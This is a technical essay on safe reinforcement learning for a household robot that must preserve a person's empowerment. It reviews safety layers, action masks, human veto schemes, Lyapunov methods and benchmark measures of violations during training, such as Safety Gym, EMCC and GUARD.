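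Suppose the household robot must leave a gap of at least 80 cm beside it in the corridor, and the gap is now 90 cm. The policy outputs a move of 20 cm forward and 30 cm sideways, which would leave 60 cm. The signal is the negative of the gap, so $\bar c = -90$ and $C = -80$. Only sideways movement narrows the gap, so $g = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda^* = -90 + 30 + 80 = 20$. The robot still drives 20 cm forward, but only 10 cm sideways.

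The width of the gap works as a signal because it changes smoothly, but empowerment often doesn't. In the corridor example, empowerment drops from 3 bits to 1 at the moment the gap becomes too narrow to walk through, and a straight-line prediction made just before then would miss the drop. To enforce an empowerment floor, the designer has to find physical quantities that can stand in for empowerment and set their limits with a safety margin. The formula also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. With two people in a narrow kitchen, both floors may matter, and the robot then needs a slower numerical solver.

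Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks with 10 random seeds each. In two tasks a ball follows a moving target inside a bounded region, and in the other two a spaceship flies between walls. After every training episode they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation. With the layer, no evaluation episode did, on any task or seed. When they instead penalised the agent for approaching the boundary, many episodes ended in violations, whatever the width of the penalised zone.

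The count of zero violations excludes pre-training. To fit the prediction network, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending when the agent crossed a boundary or ran out of time. Up to 1,000 violations per task could therefore have occurred before the count began. The designer can't avoid these violations by collecting tamer data. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well.

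During the first hour of training, the layer determines much of what the robot does. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) points out that the policy typically proposes forbidden actions at that stage. A person near the robot therefore depends almost entirely on the prediction network, so the designer should test that network in the person's actual rooms before switching the robot on.

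### Rules, shields and masks

A robot that chooses from a list of actions can use a mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to parking in the doorway, 0.3 to driving through it and 0.2 to waiting in the hall. The mask removes the first and divides the others by 0.5, so they become 0.6 and 0.4. A shield similarly blocks actions using formal rules, which can also cover sequences of events. For example, a rule can require the robot to keep a door clear until someone has gone through it.

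A robot can easily check the rule "never block the only exit." Before each move, it marks its next position on the floor plan as occupied and searches for a path from the person to the street. If there is no path, it must choose another move. With a correct map, this works from the first step. But a person who can reach only her own room and the street has 1 bit of empowerment, so the robot can obey the rule and still leave her below a 2-bit empowerment floor. The robot can use the same search to check the floor directly, by counting the places she can reach and rejecting any move that leaves fewer than four.

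The search misses whatever is not on the map, such as a crate or a locked door. In general, a mask needs both a rule and a way to recognise whether the rule applies. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) give the agent the rule and let it learn to recognise whether the rule applies. One of their tasks is Sudoku with pictures of handwritten digits. The agent knows that it may not repeat a number in a row or column, but it doesn't know at first which numbers the pictures show.

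At each step, a network estimates the facts about the current state, and a logical circuit rules out impossible combinations, such as a cell that holds two numbers. The mask then blocks every action that would break a rule if the most likely remaining combination were true. After each action, the agent learns whether a violation occurred, and every 1,000 steps it retrains the network on those labels.

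Han and colleagues tested this on 16 puzzle tasks with 5 seeds each, counting an episode as a violation if it contained at least one forbidden action. The masked agent's final violation rates ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 100% on 13 of the tasks. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because PPO-Lagrangian received only a penalty signal of 1 for each forbidden action and had to infer the rules. In a separate test on a single bad move, PPO-Lagrangian became less likely to repeat that one move, whereas the masked agent became less likely to make four related ones.

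The masked agent's violation rate was highest early in training because the mask was still untrained, but it stayed below the rates of PPO and PPO-Lagrangian throughout. In a home, the person would be exposed to these early violations unless the designer trained the recognition network beforehand.

Relying on the most likely description is also risky. If the network gives a 60% chance that the back door is unlocked, the mask counts that door as a second exit and lets the robot block the front door, even though there is a 40% chance that this blocks the only way out. To enforce an empowerment floor, the mask should forbid the move unless the second exit is nearly certain.

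### A person with a veto

When nobody can write down a rule for blocking harmful actions, a person can watch the agent and block them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, such as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the human substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.

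The researchers then trained a second network, the blocker, on the human's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. They set a low threshold for blocking an action because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless intervention.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agent caused no catastrophes, while an agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, where the character can die in many ways, deaths fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, but the agent kept finding situations that the blocker misjudged. A household filter with the same failure rate would let through about one harmful action in every ten sessions of 1,000 steps. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their scheme would need years of human labour for some other Atari games.

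The best count of violations over a whole training run comes from a driving study. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes an agent that learned in a simulator while a human could take the wheel. The agent averaged 30.14 critical failures over the whole of training, compared with 2,767.77 for a conventional method with a similar success rate in tests. The human supervised for nearly 50 minutes and provided demonstrations in 27% of the steps. The human veto therefore prevented about 99% of the failures. Even so, 30 critical failures would be far too many on real streets.

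*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) derives a training-safety guarantee from a guardian who takes over, and relies on the guardian to judge what is dangerous. It is harder to judge what threatens an empowerment floor than what is dangerous in driving. An overseer can see a robot about to hit someone, but may not notice that a crate has just blocked a sleeping person's way to the bathroom. A display of the places the person can still reach would help. Supervision is also tiring, and *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) notes that continuous oversight places heavy demands on operators and complicates large-scale use.

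### Harm that no single action causes

A one-step filter works when the robot can still avoid the harm at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that can be avoided this late. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Dalal and colleagues likewise restrict their method to physical systems whose actions have fairly short-term consequences.

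*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) gives a better definition of a bad action as one after which failure can no longer be avoided. A car that accelerates toward an obstacle until it is too close to brake in time will crash, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Similarly, a robot that can push crates but not pull them can't retrieve a crate once it has pushed it into a corner. The crate may not obstruct anyone until the robot moves the furniture next to it a week later.

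A person can also lose control through a series of reductions too small for the filter to detect. Suppose the estimator has an error of 0.1 bits, so the filter ignores any action that appears to reduce empowerment by less than that. A robot that tidies a house could reduce the person's empowerment by 0.05 bits each time it puts something away. If she starts with 3 bits, she is below the 2-bit floor after 21 such actions, though each one passed the check. The filter should therefore compare her empowerment with what it would be in a session where the robot never acted, as the cost defined earlier does, and not with its level at the previous step.

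A filter that checks each action before the robot takes it still misses some cases. Suppose the robot stacks boxes against the back door on Monday, which is acceptable because the front door works. On Tuesday the front door jams. Neither exit is now usable, and the robot did nothing on Tuesday that the filter could have stopped. A designer can guard against this by requiring two clear exits instead of one. A harder problem is that a person may gradually stop doing things for herself because the robot always does them first. Each act of help looks harmless, but she may lose effective empowerment without the robot ever obstructing her.

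### Spreading the limit over individual states

Lyapunov methods look further ahead by converting a limit on the total cost into a limit on each action. The name comes from control theory, where engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a system stays stable. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, begin with a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already respects the limit $d$. The difference between the limit and the baseline's expected cost is spare, and the method spreads it over time:

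$$Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,\pi_B(s)) \le \tilde\epsilon, \qquad \tilde\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(d - J_c(\pi_B)\big).$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost if the robot takes action $a$ now and follows the baseline afterwards. The new action's expected cost may exceed that of the baseline's action by at most $\tilde\epsilon$. With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this allowance is $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$ per step. The discounted sum of the allowances is 4, so the total cost can't exceed 5. If an action breaks the condition, the robot replaces it with the nearest action that meets it, using nearly the same formula as the safety layer. After each update, the new policy can serve as the next baseline.

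In principle, this filter stops the robot from leaving the crate in the corridor overnight. If the person will lose 3 bit-steps because of the crate when she gets up 100 steps later, the discounted loss is about 1.1, far above the allowance. But discounting makes the filter miss late harms here too. If she gets up 500 steps later, the discounted loss is below the allowance, and the filter lets the robot leave the crate there.

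The method also needs accurate estimates of $Q_c$, which the robot has to learn. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that because of errors in these estimates, their practical algorithms have no provable safety guarantee. On simulated tasks with 10 seeds, the cost quickly settled below the limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost hovered around it. This is good evidence of compliance for most of training, but not for the first hour. On a simulated navigation task with 50 runs, every method they tried ended above the limit.

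Chow and colleagues then put one of the trained policies on a 150 kg robot in an office, where it travelled 500 metres through narrow corridors and around people. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stayed where it was, which they describe as the behaviour they wanted. Stopping makes sense when the constraint limits the energy of collisions, but if it limits lost empowerment, a robot that stops in a narrow corridor may be causing the violation. The baseline policy for an empowerment floor must therefore include somewhere harmless for the robot to go.

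### Widening a known safe set

A designer can start with a cautious policy and let the robot learn what else is safe. *ActSafe* (2024) keeps a set of policies that are safe even under pessimistic assumptions. It chooses the policy in this set whose results are most uncertain under its model of the world. The new data reduce this uncertainty, so more policies qualify as safe.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine this kind of exploration with learning the task. Their method, SOOPER, runs the following check at every step:

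1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The robot adds up the cost so far in this session.
3. It adds a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then hands over to the safe policy. The estimate includes a penalty for how uncertain the model is.
4. If the sum is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the safe policy takes over.

Suppose the limit is 5 bit-steps per session and the robot has used 2. It proposes to cross the corridor while the person is nearby. The model predicts that crossing will use 1 more, and the uncertainty penalty adds 2.5. The total is 5.5, which exceeds the limit, so the safe policy takes over. After more sessions, the penalty has fallen to 1 and the total is 4, so the robot may cross.

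Between sessions, the robot practises in its own model of the world, where it can try dangerous actions without hurting anyone. A practice session ends as soon as the safe policy would have taken over, and the robot then receives a final reward equal to what the safe policy could be relied on to earn from that point. The robot therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover when it can earn more by continuing. A bonus also encourages it to visit situations that the model predicts poorly.

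In the first hour, the robot often falls back on the safe policy and may perform little better than that policy would alone. Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost recorded during training, which is more useful to a designer than the final cost. In five tasks where the safe policy came from an inaccurate simulator, with five seeds each, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five runs, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the safe policy. The simulated costs were generally averages over 128 sessions, so individual sessions may have gone over the limit.

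With high probability, the guarantee covers the expected cost of every policy used in training. It holds only if the safe policy works from any state the robot might reach and the model's error estimates are accurate. It also assumes that small changes in an action have small effects, which is false for a switch that locks a door. Each session starts from a reset, whereas in a home, a crate left in the corridor yesterday may still be there today. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states and learning without resets among the open problems.

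### One session in 39

A simple calculation shows how much untested behaviour a safe starting policy allows. Suppose the limit is an average shortfall of 0.1 bits, the safe policy costs 0.05, and the worst untested behaviour costs 2. If the robot uses untested behaviour in a share $p$ of sessions, then

$$0.05\,(1-p) + 2p \le 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{0.05}{1.95} \approx \frac{1}{39}.$$

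In 39 sessions, the robot may follow the safe policy 38 times and try something new once. The total is $38 \times 0.05 + 2 = 3.9$ bits, or exactly 0.1 bits per session. This is the earlier coin-toss formula with different numbers.

The calculation limits the average shortfall but doesn't protect the person in the thirty-ninth session. With a 2-bit floor, a shortfall of 2 bits means that nothing that person does makes any difference for the entire session. If the robot visits a different home each day, one household in 39 may get this worst case while the other 38 hardly notice the robot.

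The robot can use a new behaviour much more often if it has a tighter bound on the worst case. If it can show that the behaviour reduces human empowerment by at most 0.5 bits, it may use the behaviour in $0.05/0.45$ of sessions, or one in nine. If the worst case is 0.1 bits, it may use the behaviour in every session, and no single session will exceed the limit.

The designer can also spread the risk within each session. In a session of 1,000 steps, the limit allows 100 bit-steps and the safe policy uses 50. Each untested step adds at most 1.95 bit-steps, so the robot may take 25 of them before the safe policy resumes. A person might lose all influence for 25 steps in every session, which most people would probably prefer to losing it for one whole session in every 39. But this works only if the harm ends when the safe policy takes over, so it doesn't help with lasting harm such as a locked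 door.

### Whether a strict filter prevents learning

Blocking actions can make it harder for a robot to learn. Brahmanage and colleagues explain that projection can turn many different proposals into the same corrected action, so the policy may get no signal about which proposal was better. They avoid most of this with a network that converts the policy's output directly into allowed actions, though they keep a final projection step in case the network is wrong. A filter that is too cautious can also prevent the agent from doing its task. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very strict blocker and relaxing it until the agent can learn.

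The experiments mostly suggest that blocking harmful actions helps agents learn. Agents improved faster when a human blocked their harmful actions than when they only received penalties. The spaceship learned its task only with the safety layer, because without it the spaceship kept hitting a wall, which ended the episode before it could find the target. With the layer, the spaceship also gradually learned to steer away from the walls itself, so the layer corrected it less often.

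In all of these results, though, the agents could do well without leaving the safe region. In a case like the two switches, a strict filter does prevent learning. Unless the designer can tell the robot which switch is which, the robot has to leave that part of the job undone, which is usually reasonable for a chore that saves a few minutes.

The filter has to stay on even after the robot seems to have learned. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues first trained an agent under a human veto and then switched to penalties alone. The agent mostly avoided the forbidden zone but never stopped entering it, because it periodically forgot how bad the zone was and had to relearn this by going in. Since the filter changes how the robot behaves, the designer should also measure the person's empowerment with the filter running.

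## What Safety Gym and its successors show about violations during training

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested their own methods on tasks they had picked. A benchmark makes results easier to compare because every method faces the same robots, tasks and costs. The best-known benchmark for constrained learning is Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released it to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train, according to the release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019).

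In this section, a violation is a single step with a cost, and the excess is how far a policy's average cost per session is above the limit.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes 18 environments with constraints, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. Point is a simple robot that turns and drives on a flat surface. Car has two separately driven wheels. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to coordinate 12 controls before it can travel.

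In the Goal task the robot travels to a series of marked places, in Button it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a series of places. Each environment has some combination of circles on the floor that the robot must not enter, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The harder level has more of them. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each session, so the robot can't succeed by memorising one route.

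Each session has 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average of 25 steps per session in which the robot does anything unsafe. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

### Cost rate

To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues use the cost rate:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{all costs incurred during training}}{\text{all steps taken during training}}.$$

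The cost rate covers everything the robot did during training, including its clumsy first attempts, which tests of the finished policy leave out. If the limit is a cost of 25 per 1,000 steps, a run whose average session stays within the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

That target allows a lot of harm. A run exactly on target contains $0.025 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 250{,}000$ steps in violation, or 2.5 million for the quadruped. At one step per second, the shorter run would last about 116 days and include nearly 70 hours of violations. The quadruped's run would last a little over three years and include 29 days of violations.

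Ray and colleagues prefer a rate to a total because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also count all costs, including those within the limit, arguing that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. But they acknowledge that a much longer run could "average away" bad behaviour early in training. Suppose a robot has 250 violations in each of its first 1,000 sessions and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.25 after those sessions, 0.025 after 10,000 sessions and 0.0125 after 20,000. The rate falls from ten times the target to half of it, while the total stays at 250,000 violations.

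A cost rate also can't distinguish steady costs from swings, as Ray and colleagues note.

### The 2019 results

The published scores are relative to PPO, the standard training method, without any constraint. For each environment, Ray and colleagues divided a method's return (its total reward per session), final excess and cost rate by PPO's. They then averaged over the 18 environments:

| Method | Return | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate during training |
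|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region method on which CPO builds.

The excess is scored as a fraction of PPO's excess, so 0.026 does not mean that the final policy was 2.6% above the limit. If PPO ended with a cost of 100 per session, 75 above the limit of 25, a score of 0.026 would correspond to a cost of about 27, and CPO's 0.593 to about 69. By this measure, the Lagrangian methods finished close to the limit, while CPO finished well above it.

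The relative cost rate of 0.245 in the third column meets the target of 0.025 only where unconstrained PPO has a cost rate of about 0.1 or less. In the car's button tasks, its plotted cost rate reaches about 0.3. At the average ratio, PPO-Lagrangian would then have a rate of 0.074, almost three times the target. So the averages don't show how many training runs complied, even though the final policies nearly did.

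These results reversed the 2017 finding, in which CPO held costs near the limit while the Lagrangian method often missed it during training. Ray and colleagues conclude that approximation errors kept CPO from fully satisfying the constraint in nearly all the new environments, and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. They left out the failure predictor used in 2017, but that probably explains only part of the reversal, since CPO had been close to the limit even without it.

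CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods on both final excess and cost rate. The final excess leaves out the Lagrangian methods' early violations, but the cost rate includes them, so leaving them out doesn't fully explain why the Lagrangian methods scored better. However, Ray and colleagues tuned each type of method by hand and warn that their scores don't show the best that each could do. With three seeds per environment, small differences mean little.

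### Why the quadruped looked safe

The averages for each robot show where the overall scores come from:

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian: return, excess, cost rate | CPO: return, excess, cost rate |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348, 0.054, 0.278 | 1.005, 0.353, 0.514 |
| Car | 0.373, 0.004, 0.238 | 0.794, 0.361, 0.545 |
| Doggo | 0.0, 0.021, 0.218 | 0.552, 1.065, 0.878 |

With PPO-Lagrangian, the quadruped had the lowest cost rate of the three robots and a return of zero. TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 5% of PPO's return. CPO earned more than half of PPO's return, but its final policies exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO's did. The quadruped accounts for about 60% of CPO's average excess across all environments.

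Ray and colleagues found that the constrained methods struggled when the quadruped had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. Unconstrained methods taught it to walk and earn high returns, and the Lagrangian methods could avoid hazards and still earn some reward with simpler robots. One likely reason for the difficulty is that penalties begin with the robot's first careless movements, while much of the reward comes only after it can coordinate 12 controls. The multiplier can then make the penalties for moving outweigh the reward before the robot has learned to move well enough to earn more.

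A robot that never sets out for the goal will rarely cross the hazards on the way, so its cost rate will be low. A designer should therefore read the cost and return columns together, and treat a low cost with a return near zero as a failure to learn the task.

These scores reflect how one team implemented and tuned five methods in 2019, and later benchmarks have changed parts of the ranking.

### How long the worst violation lasts

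Two robots with the same cost rate can treat a person very differently. Suppose each keeps the person's empowerment below the floor for 100 steps of a 1,000-step session, a cost rate of 0.1. One robot crosses the corridor 100 times, making the person wait one step each time, while the other blocks the corridor for 100 steps in a row.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that separates these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. Training produces a series of batches of sessions. For a batch $D$,

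$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MCC}_D\big],$$

where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unbroken run of costly steps in session $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the number of steps in that session. The first robot above scores 0.001 and the second 0.1.

They calculate the measure separately for the first, middle and last third of training, so that good behaviour later can't hide a bad start. They can also average over only the worst batches, and their Safety-Gymnasium results use only the worst tenth.

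Their own test environment, Circle2D, asks a robot to get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone around it. Sessions last 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. The hardest level has extra gaps in the zone that lead to dead ends. These are averages over three seeds:

| Method | Cost rate | EMCC in each third of training | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.28 |
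| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 9.00 |

WCSAC is a Lagrangian method that constrains the average cost of the worst sessions instead of all sessions. It had the same cost rate as CPO, but in the last third of training its EMCC was 0.50, or 25 consecutive steps in a 50-step session, while CPO's was 0.20, or 10 steps. The comparison favored WCSAC, because the measure takes the worst session in each batch, and CPO's batches contained ten sessions while WCSAC's contained one.

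WCSAC had longer violations during training than CPO, but its final policy almost never entered the zone, while CPO's final policy broke the limit. For a home robot, the choice between them would depend on whether it was trained in the home.

EMCC can be misleading on its own. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC for the last two thirds of training because its policy took a short route straight through the forbidden zone. Nine steps out of 50 is 0.18, almost exactly its EMCC. According to Eckel and colleagues, a low, steady EMCC combined with a steady cost above the limit suggests that the method has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

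The experiments also included three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On one, a version of the Goal task with the point robot, CPO had a cost rate of 0.01 during training, but its final cost averaged 42.6 per session, above the limit of 25. The worse half of the final test sessions averaged 85.2, exactly twice the overall average, so the better half had no cost. Each seed had only ten test sessions, so a few bad ones could have produced this result.

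EMCC usually fell during training with on-policy methods, which learn only from the latest batch of experience, so the longest violations tended to come early, when a person would know the robot least. Off-policy methods, which also reuse older experience, showed no such trend. When a simulated hopping robot had to stay below a speed limit, one off-policy method's EMCC rose from 0.61 in the first third of training to 0.97 in the last.

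Different batch sizes weaken some of the comparisons between the two types. On a circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC in the middle third was 0.77, compared with 0.26 for an off-policy Lagrangian method whose cost rate was about twice as high. Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that the off-policy method explored more safely. But TRPO-Lagrangian's figure comes from the worst of 20 sessions in each batch, while the off-policy method's batches had one session each, so some of the gap would appear even if the two methods behaved identically.

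When applied to an empowerment floor, the measure also ignores how far below the floor the person is, and a single step without a violation resets the count. A robot that blocks the corridor for 499 steps, lets the person through for one and blocks it for another 500 scores 0.5, although the person was below the floor for 999 of the 1,000 steps. A designer could reset the count only after a recovery of, say, 20 steps.

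### What newer software changed

Safety-Gymnasium has largely replaced Safety Gym. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls it a "modern successor" with more varied tasks and a more faithful simulation. Safety-Gymnasium keeps the navigation tasks and adds others, such as running without exceeding a speed limit.

The widest comparison on it comes from the software library OmniSafe, whose *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for about 20 methods after 10 million steps, again with a cost limit of 25. CPO's final cost was within the limit on all six speed-limit tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian's was within it on five. On the eight navigation tasks, CPO's cost was above the limit every time and averaged 40, compared with 33 for PPO-Lagrangian and 29 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

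The difference is smaller than in 2019. Scored in roughly the 2019 way, CPO's excess on these eight navigation tasks averages about 16% of PPO's, compared with about 36% for the same two robots in 2019. The two sets of tasks differ because the OmniSafe results leave out Push. CPO's return also fell, from 79–100% of PPO's in 2019 to about 27%, which is close to TRPO-Lagrangian's in the OmniSafe results. So the newer version of CPO complies better partly by doing less of the task, as the Lagrangian methods already did.

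Costs varied widely between sessions. On the easier Goal task with the point robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 25.8, almost exactly at the limit, but the standard deviation was 35, so many sessions must have been far from the limit.

Some entries in the table look better than they are. On several tasks, two methods that use early termination have a cost of exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of zero, as one would expect if the simulator ended every session as soon as its cost reached the limit. Early termination has no equivalent in a home, because a robot switched off after 25 steps in the corridor would still be there.

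OmniSafe plots how costs changed during training, but its tables give only the final figures. A designer who wants a cost rate has to calculate it from the training data.

### Training costs in GUARD

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports both figures for every task in its benchmark. The benchmark adds robot arms, a drone and several walking robots, as well as tasks in which the robot chases moving targets or keeps them out of an area. The cost limit was zero, so the methods were supposed to avoid all costs. Most robots trained for 6 million steps and the hardest ones for 30 million, with two seeds each.

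These are some results for reaching goals among eight hazards. The last column multiplies the cost rate by the number of training steps:

| Robot and method | Return | Final cost per session | Cost rate during training | Total training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, unconstrained | 26.2 | 7.5 | 0.0067 | 40,000 |
| Point, TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 | 2.5 | 0.0034 | 20,000 |
| Point, CPO | 25.9 | 3.2 | 0.0036 | 22,000 |
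| Three-joint arm, unconstrained | 19.9 | 23.9 | 0.0293 | 176,000 |
| Three-joint arm, TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 2.1 | 0.0057 | 34,000 |
| Three-joint arm, safety layer | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.0115 | 69,000 |
| Four-legged ant, unconstrained | 59.4 | 8.0 | 0.0097 | 291,000 |
| Four-legged ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 35.0 | 2.8 | 0.0056 | 168,000 |
| Four-legged ant, safety layer | 24.1 | 46.0 | 0.0355 | 1,065,000 |

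On the simplest robot, the Lagrangian method and CPO roughly halved safety violations during training and lost almost no reward, but neither brought violations near zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such methods can hardly achieve zero violations even when the violation threshold is set to zero.

The robot arm results show why a designer needs both cost columns. The safety layer's final policy was about four times better than the Lagrangian method's, but the safety layer incurred twice as much cost during training. Zhao and colleagues let the filter methods train without any constraint for the first third of the run, to collect data for predicting costs. If that third had the same average cost as the unconstrained run, it accounts for about 0.0098 of the safety layer's 0.0115. Dalal and colleagues' count of zero violations likewise excluded the random episodes used to train their prediction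 network.

On the ant, the safety layer was much worse than no constraint, with over three and a half times the safety cost during training and nearly six times the final cost. The layer predicts costs with a linear model, which works for simple robots, but Zhao and colleagues found it less accurate for the complicated motion of a walking one. A filter that corrects actions using wrong predictions can steer the robot into hazards, so a filter tested on one robot may not protect people from another robot.

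Across GUARD's tasks, the Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but gave up the most reward when the robot was hard to control. CPO and its projection-based variant PCPO kept more reward but were less safe. This agrees with the 2019 ranking, although the ant trained with TRPO-Lagrangian still earned 59% of the unconstrained return, compared with zero for the quadruped in 2019. The ant's share fell to 9% when it had to push a ball to its goal.

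GUARD's cost rates can't be compared directly with Safety Gym's target of 0.025 because the hazards differ in number and arrangement. A rate of 0.0034 in one benchmark may be low because the room is less dangerous rather than because the robot is safer.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Many recent papers still rank methods by their finished policies. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks by first checking which meet the limit of 25 and then comparing reward among those. A method could violate the limit for most of its training and still rank first.

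*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has some of the strongest recent results for cost after training. Its method, JointSAC, aims for zero cost. Across 11 environments, its highest average cost was 0.03 per session, based on five training runs with 300 test sessions each. The tabulated costs are good evidence about the trained robots, but they don't cover training, for which the paper plots curves in four of the environments.

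An accurate filter can do better during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that filters that block little more than necessary can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, while matching or beating the performance of constrained methods. This result depends on having such a filter before training starts, and the GUARD results for the ant show what can happen with a poor one.

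The clearest recent figures on training come from *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for speed that averages over 10 seeds. Its cumulative violation measures how far costs exceeded the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. In the notation used earlier, it amounts to

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)}{d}.$$

Cumulative violation is the total amount by which policies exceed the cost limit, with no offset for policies that stay under it, divided by the number of policies and the limit. It detects some harm that a cost rate averages away. Suppose the limit is 25, and a robot has an average cost of 75 in the first tenth of training and 10 in the rest. Its cost rate is 0.0165, which is below the target, but its cumulative violation is $0.1 \times 50/25 = 0.2$, which shows that it exceeded the limit. Cumulative violation doesn't count costs within the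 limit, so a designer who cares about every step below the floor also needs the cost rate.

The *CRAX* results also show a trade-off between learning quickly and training safely. P3O, a version of PPO with a penalty for costs, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the highest cumulative violation on every task except one. On a task where a humanoid robot has to run below a speed limit, P3O exceeded the cost limit of 25 by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training. OmniSafe's final costs for P3O on the same kind of task are also high, at 126, though with a standard deviation of 194.

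These sources therefore answer different questions:

| Source | Final costs in the tables | Costs during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Yes | Cost rate, in tables and curves |
| Eckel and colleagues | Yes | Cost rate and EMCC, in tables |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Cost rate, in tables |
| OmniSafe | Yes | Curves only |
| *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Curves only, for four environments |

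*CRAX* belongs with the sources that put a number on training-time harm, through its cumulative violation.

Better methods may lower all these figures, but there is a limit to how far some of them can. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods without a model of the world or a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. They therefore considered methods with a model or memory more promising. SOOPER, described in the last section, is one such method.

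### Reading a benchmark table for an empowerment floor

Multiplying a cost rate by the number of training steps gives the total harm, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives the average harm per session in Safety Gym. The return shows whether the robot learned anything, and EMCC shows how long the worst violations lasted. Even with all these figures, the result may not carry over to an empowerment floor, for three reasons.

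The costs in these benchmarks come from the robot's own contact, position or speed. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists the violations in its Safety-Gymnasium tasks as touching or displacing hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits. A robot parked across a corridor does none of these. Safety Gym's Push task rewards the robot for moving a box to the right place, but has no doors that the box could block. Even some harm to objects goes unpenalized, such as knocking over the vase in the easier Goal tasks.

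These simulations contain no people who could lose control over their surroundings, and nothing in them adapts to the robot's behavior as a person would. Safety Gym's gremlins move around, and GUARD has "ghosts" that approach the robot, but the ghosts follow a fixed formula based on distances. They don't learn to avoid a robot that keeps getting in their way or stop using part of the house, as a person might. The simulator also resets the room before every session, so a benchmark would count a permanently locked door for only one session.

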